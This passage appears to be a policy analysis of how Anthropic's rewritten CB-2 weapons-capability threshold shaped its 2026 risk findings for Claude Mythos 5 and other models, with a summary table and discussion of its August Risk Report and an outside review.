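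Anthropic had reasonable replies about the two tests. It thought faulty grading had lowered the older model's score on the test of getting around checks on DNA orders. On the genetic sequence task, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the full set of sequences better, but Claude Mythos Preview was better at telling the best ones apart and designing new ones. The rewritten threshold is a smaller problem for this decision than it seems, because it is harder to reach in most respects. Still, the new definition made this a good time to run a trial with people, especially since Anthropic was unsure how much these models might speed up the work of attackers who already have expertise. Under the new CB-2, such acceleration doesn't count unless the model also replaces a specialist the team lacks.

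Mowshowitz also worried that a company could withhold one model because it is too dangerous, then use that model as the standard for deciding that the next one adds no risk. The company could then release something dangerous without extra precautions. He did not think this had happened here, because he understood that Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview over cyberattacks, not weapons.

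### How Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The new definition allows both statements to be true, because a model can help well-resourced attackers without replacing the scarce expertise that CB-2 describes. A well-funded team might become several times more likely to succeed with Mythos 5 and still do far worse than it would with a world-leading specialist, as in the invented project. A team that already has a specialist might save months of work. A model could also give significant help with known weapons but little with new ones.

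A model that could replace a leading specialist when run without safeguards would reach CB-2 no matter how well Anthropic's filters worked, so the safeguards do not explain the finding.

Under version 3.0, the two statements would have been much harder to reconcile, because a model reached the threshold by significantly helping threat actors. To keep Mythos 5 below it, Anthropic would have had to argue that the model's help did not extend to making and deploying weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. That might have been true, but it would have been a narrow argument for a model the company already considered a close call.

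The rule about unclear evidence also changed. Version 2.2 required a model to be sufficiently far from CBRN-4, and a finding that Anthropic described as "much less clear" would probably not have met that standard. Version 3.3 allowed Anthropic to report its best judgement, and its doubts did not trigger anything.

The revised definition took effect two weeks before Anthropic published this finding, probably after its staff had started testing Mythos 5. The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, and the idea of replacing world-class expertise goes back to March 2025. But when a company changes a definition so close to a difficult decision, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it wanted a better definition or an easier decision. Anthropic could have reduced suspicion by reporting whether Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold too.

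### Later models and the August Risk Report

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Probably crossed | Not crossed | Weak at open-ended research |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | CB-1 protections apply | Not crossed | Weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | A much less clear judgement |
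| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 |

Anthropic again treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. By then, it normally assumed that its strongest models had CB-1 capabilities. It applies the matching protections by default to new models at the public frontier, and has focused on developing better CB-2 tests instead of updating its CB-1 tests. This approach is cautious about protections, but it gives the public little new information about how much the models actually help novices.

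Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models and actions from the February report up to 15 July. Version 3.4, from July, allows up to 30 days between a report's cut-off date and its publication, and Anthropic used the full 30 days. The gap gives staff time to check their work, but a full report on a model released just after the cut-off can take up to six months to appear. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis sooner only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

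MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later finding, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test was the genetic sequence task in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The task was slightly older, because Anthropic had reported results from it in earlier system cards.

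Their request for more trials with people fits the definition of CB-2, which depends on whether a team can do without a leading specialist. Automated tests cannot measure how much a team gains from working with the model. Such trials matter more as the findings become less certain, and Anthropic has continued to release stronger models. It developed its Claude Fable models to make abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview more widely available. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also covers Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic acknowledges that models this capable in biology could help people create dangerous weapons.
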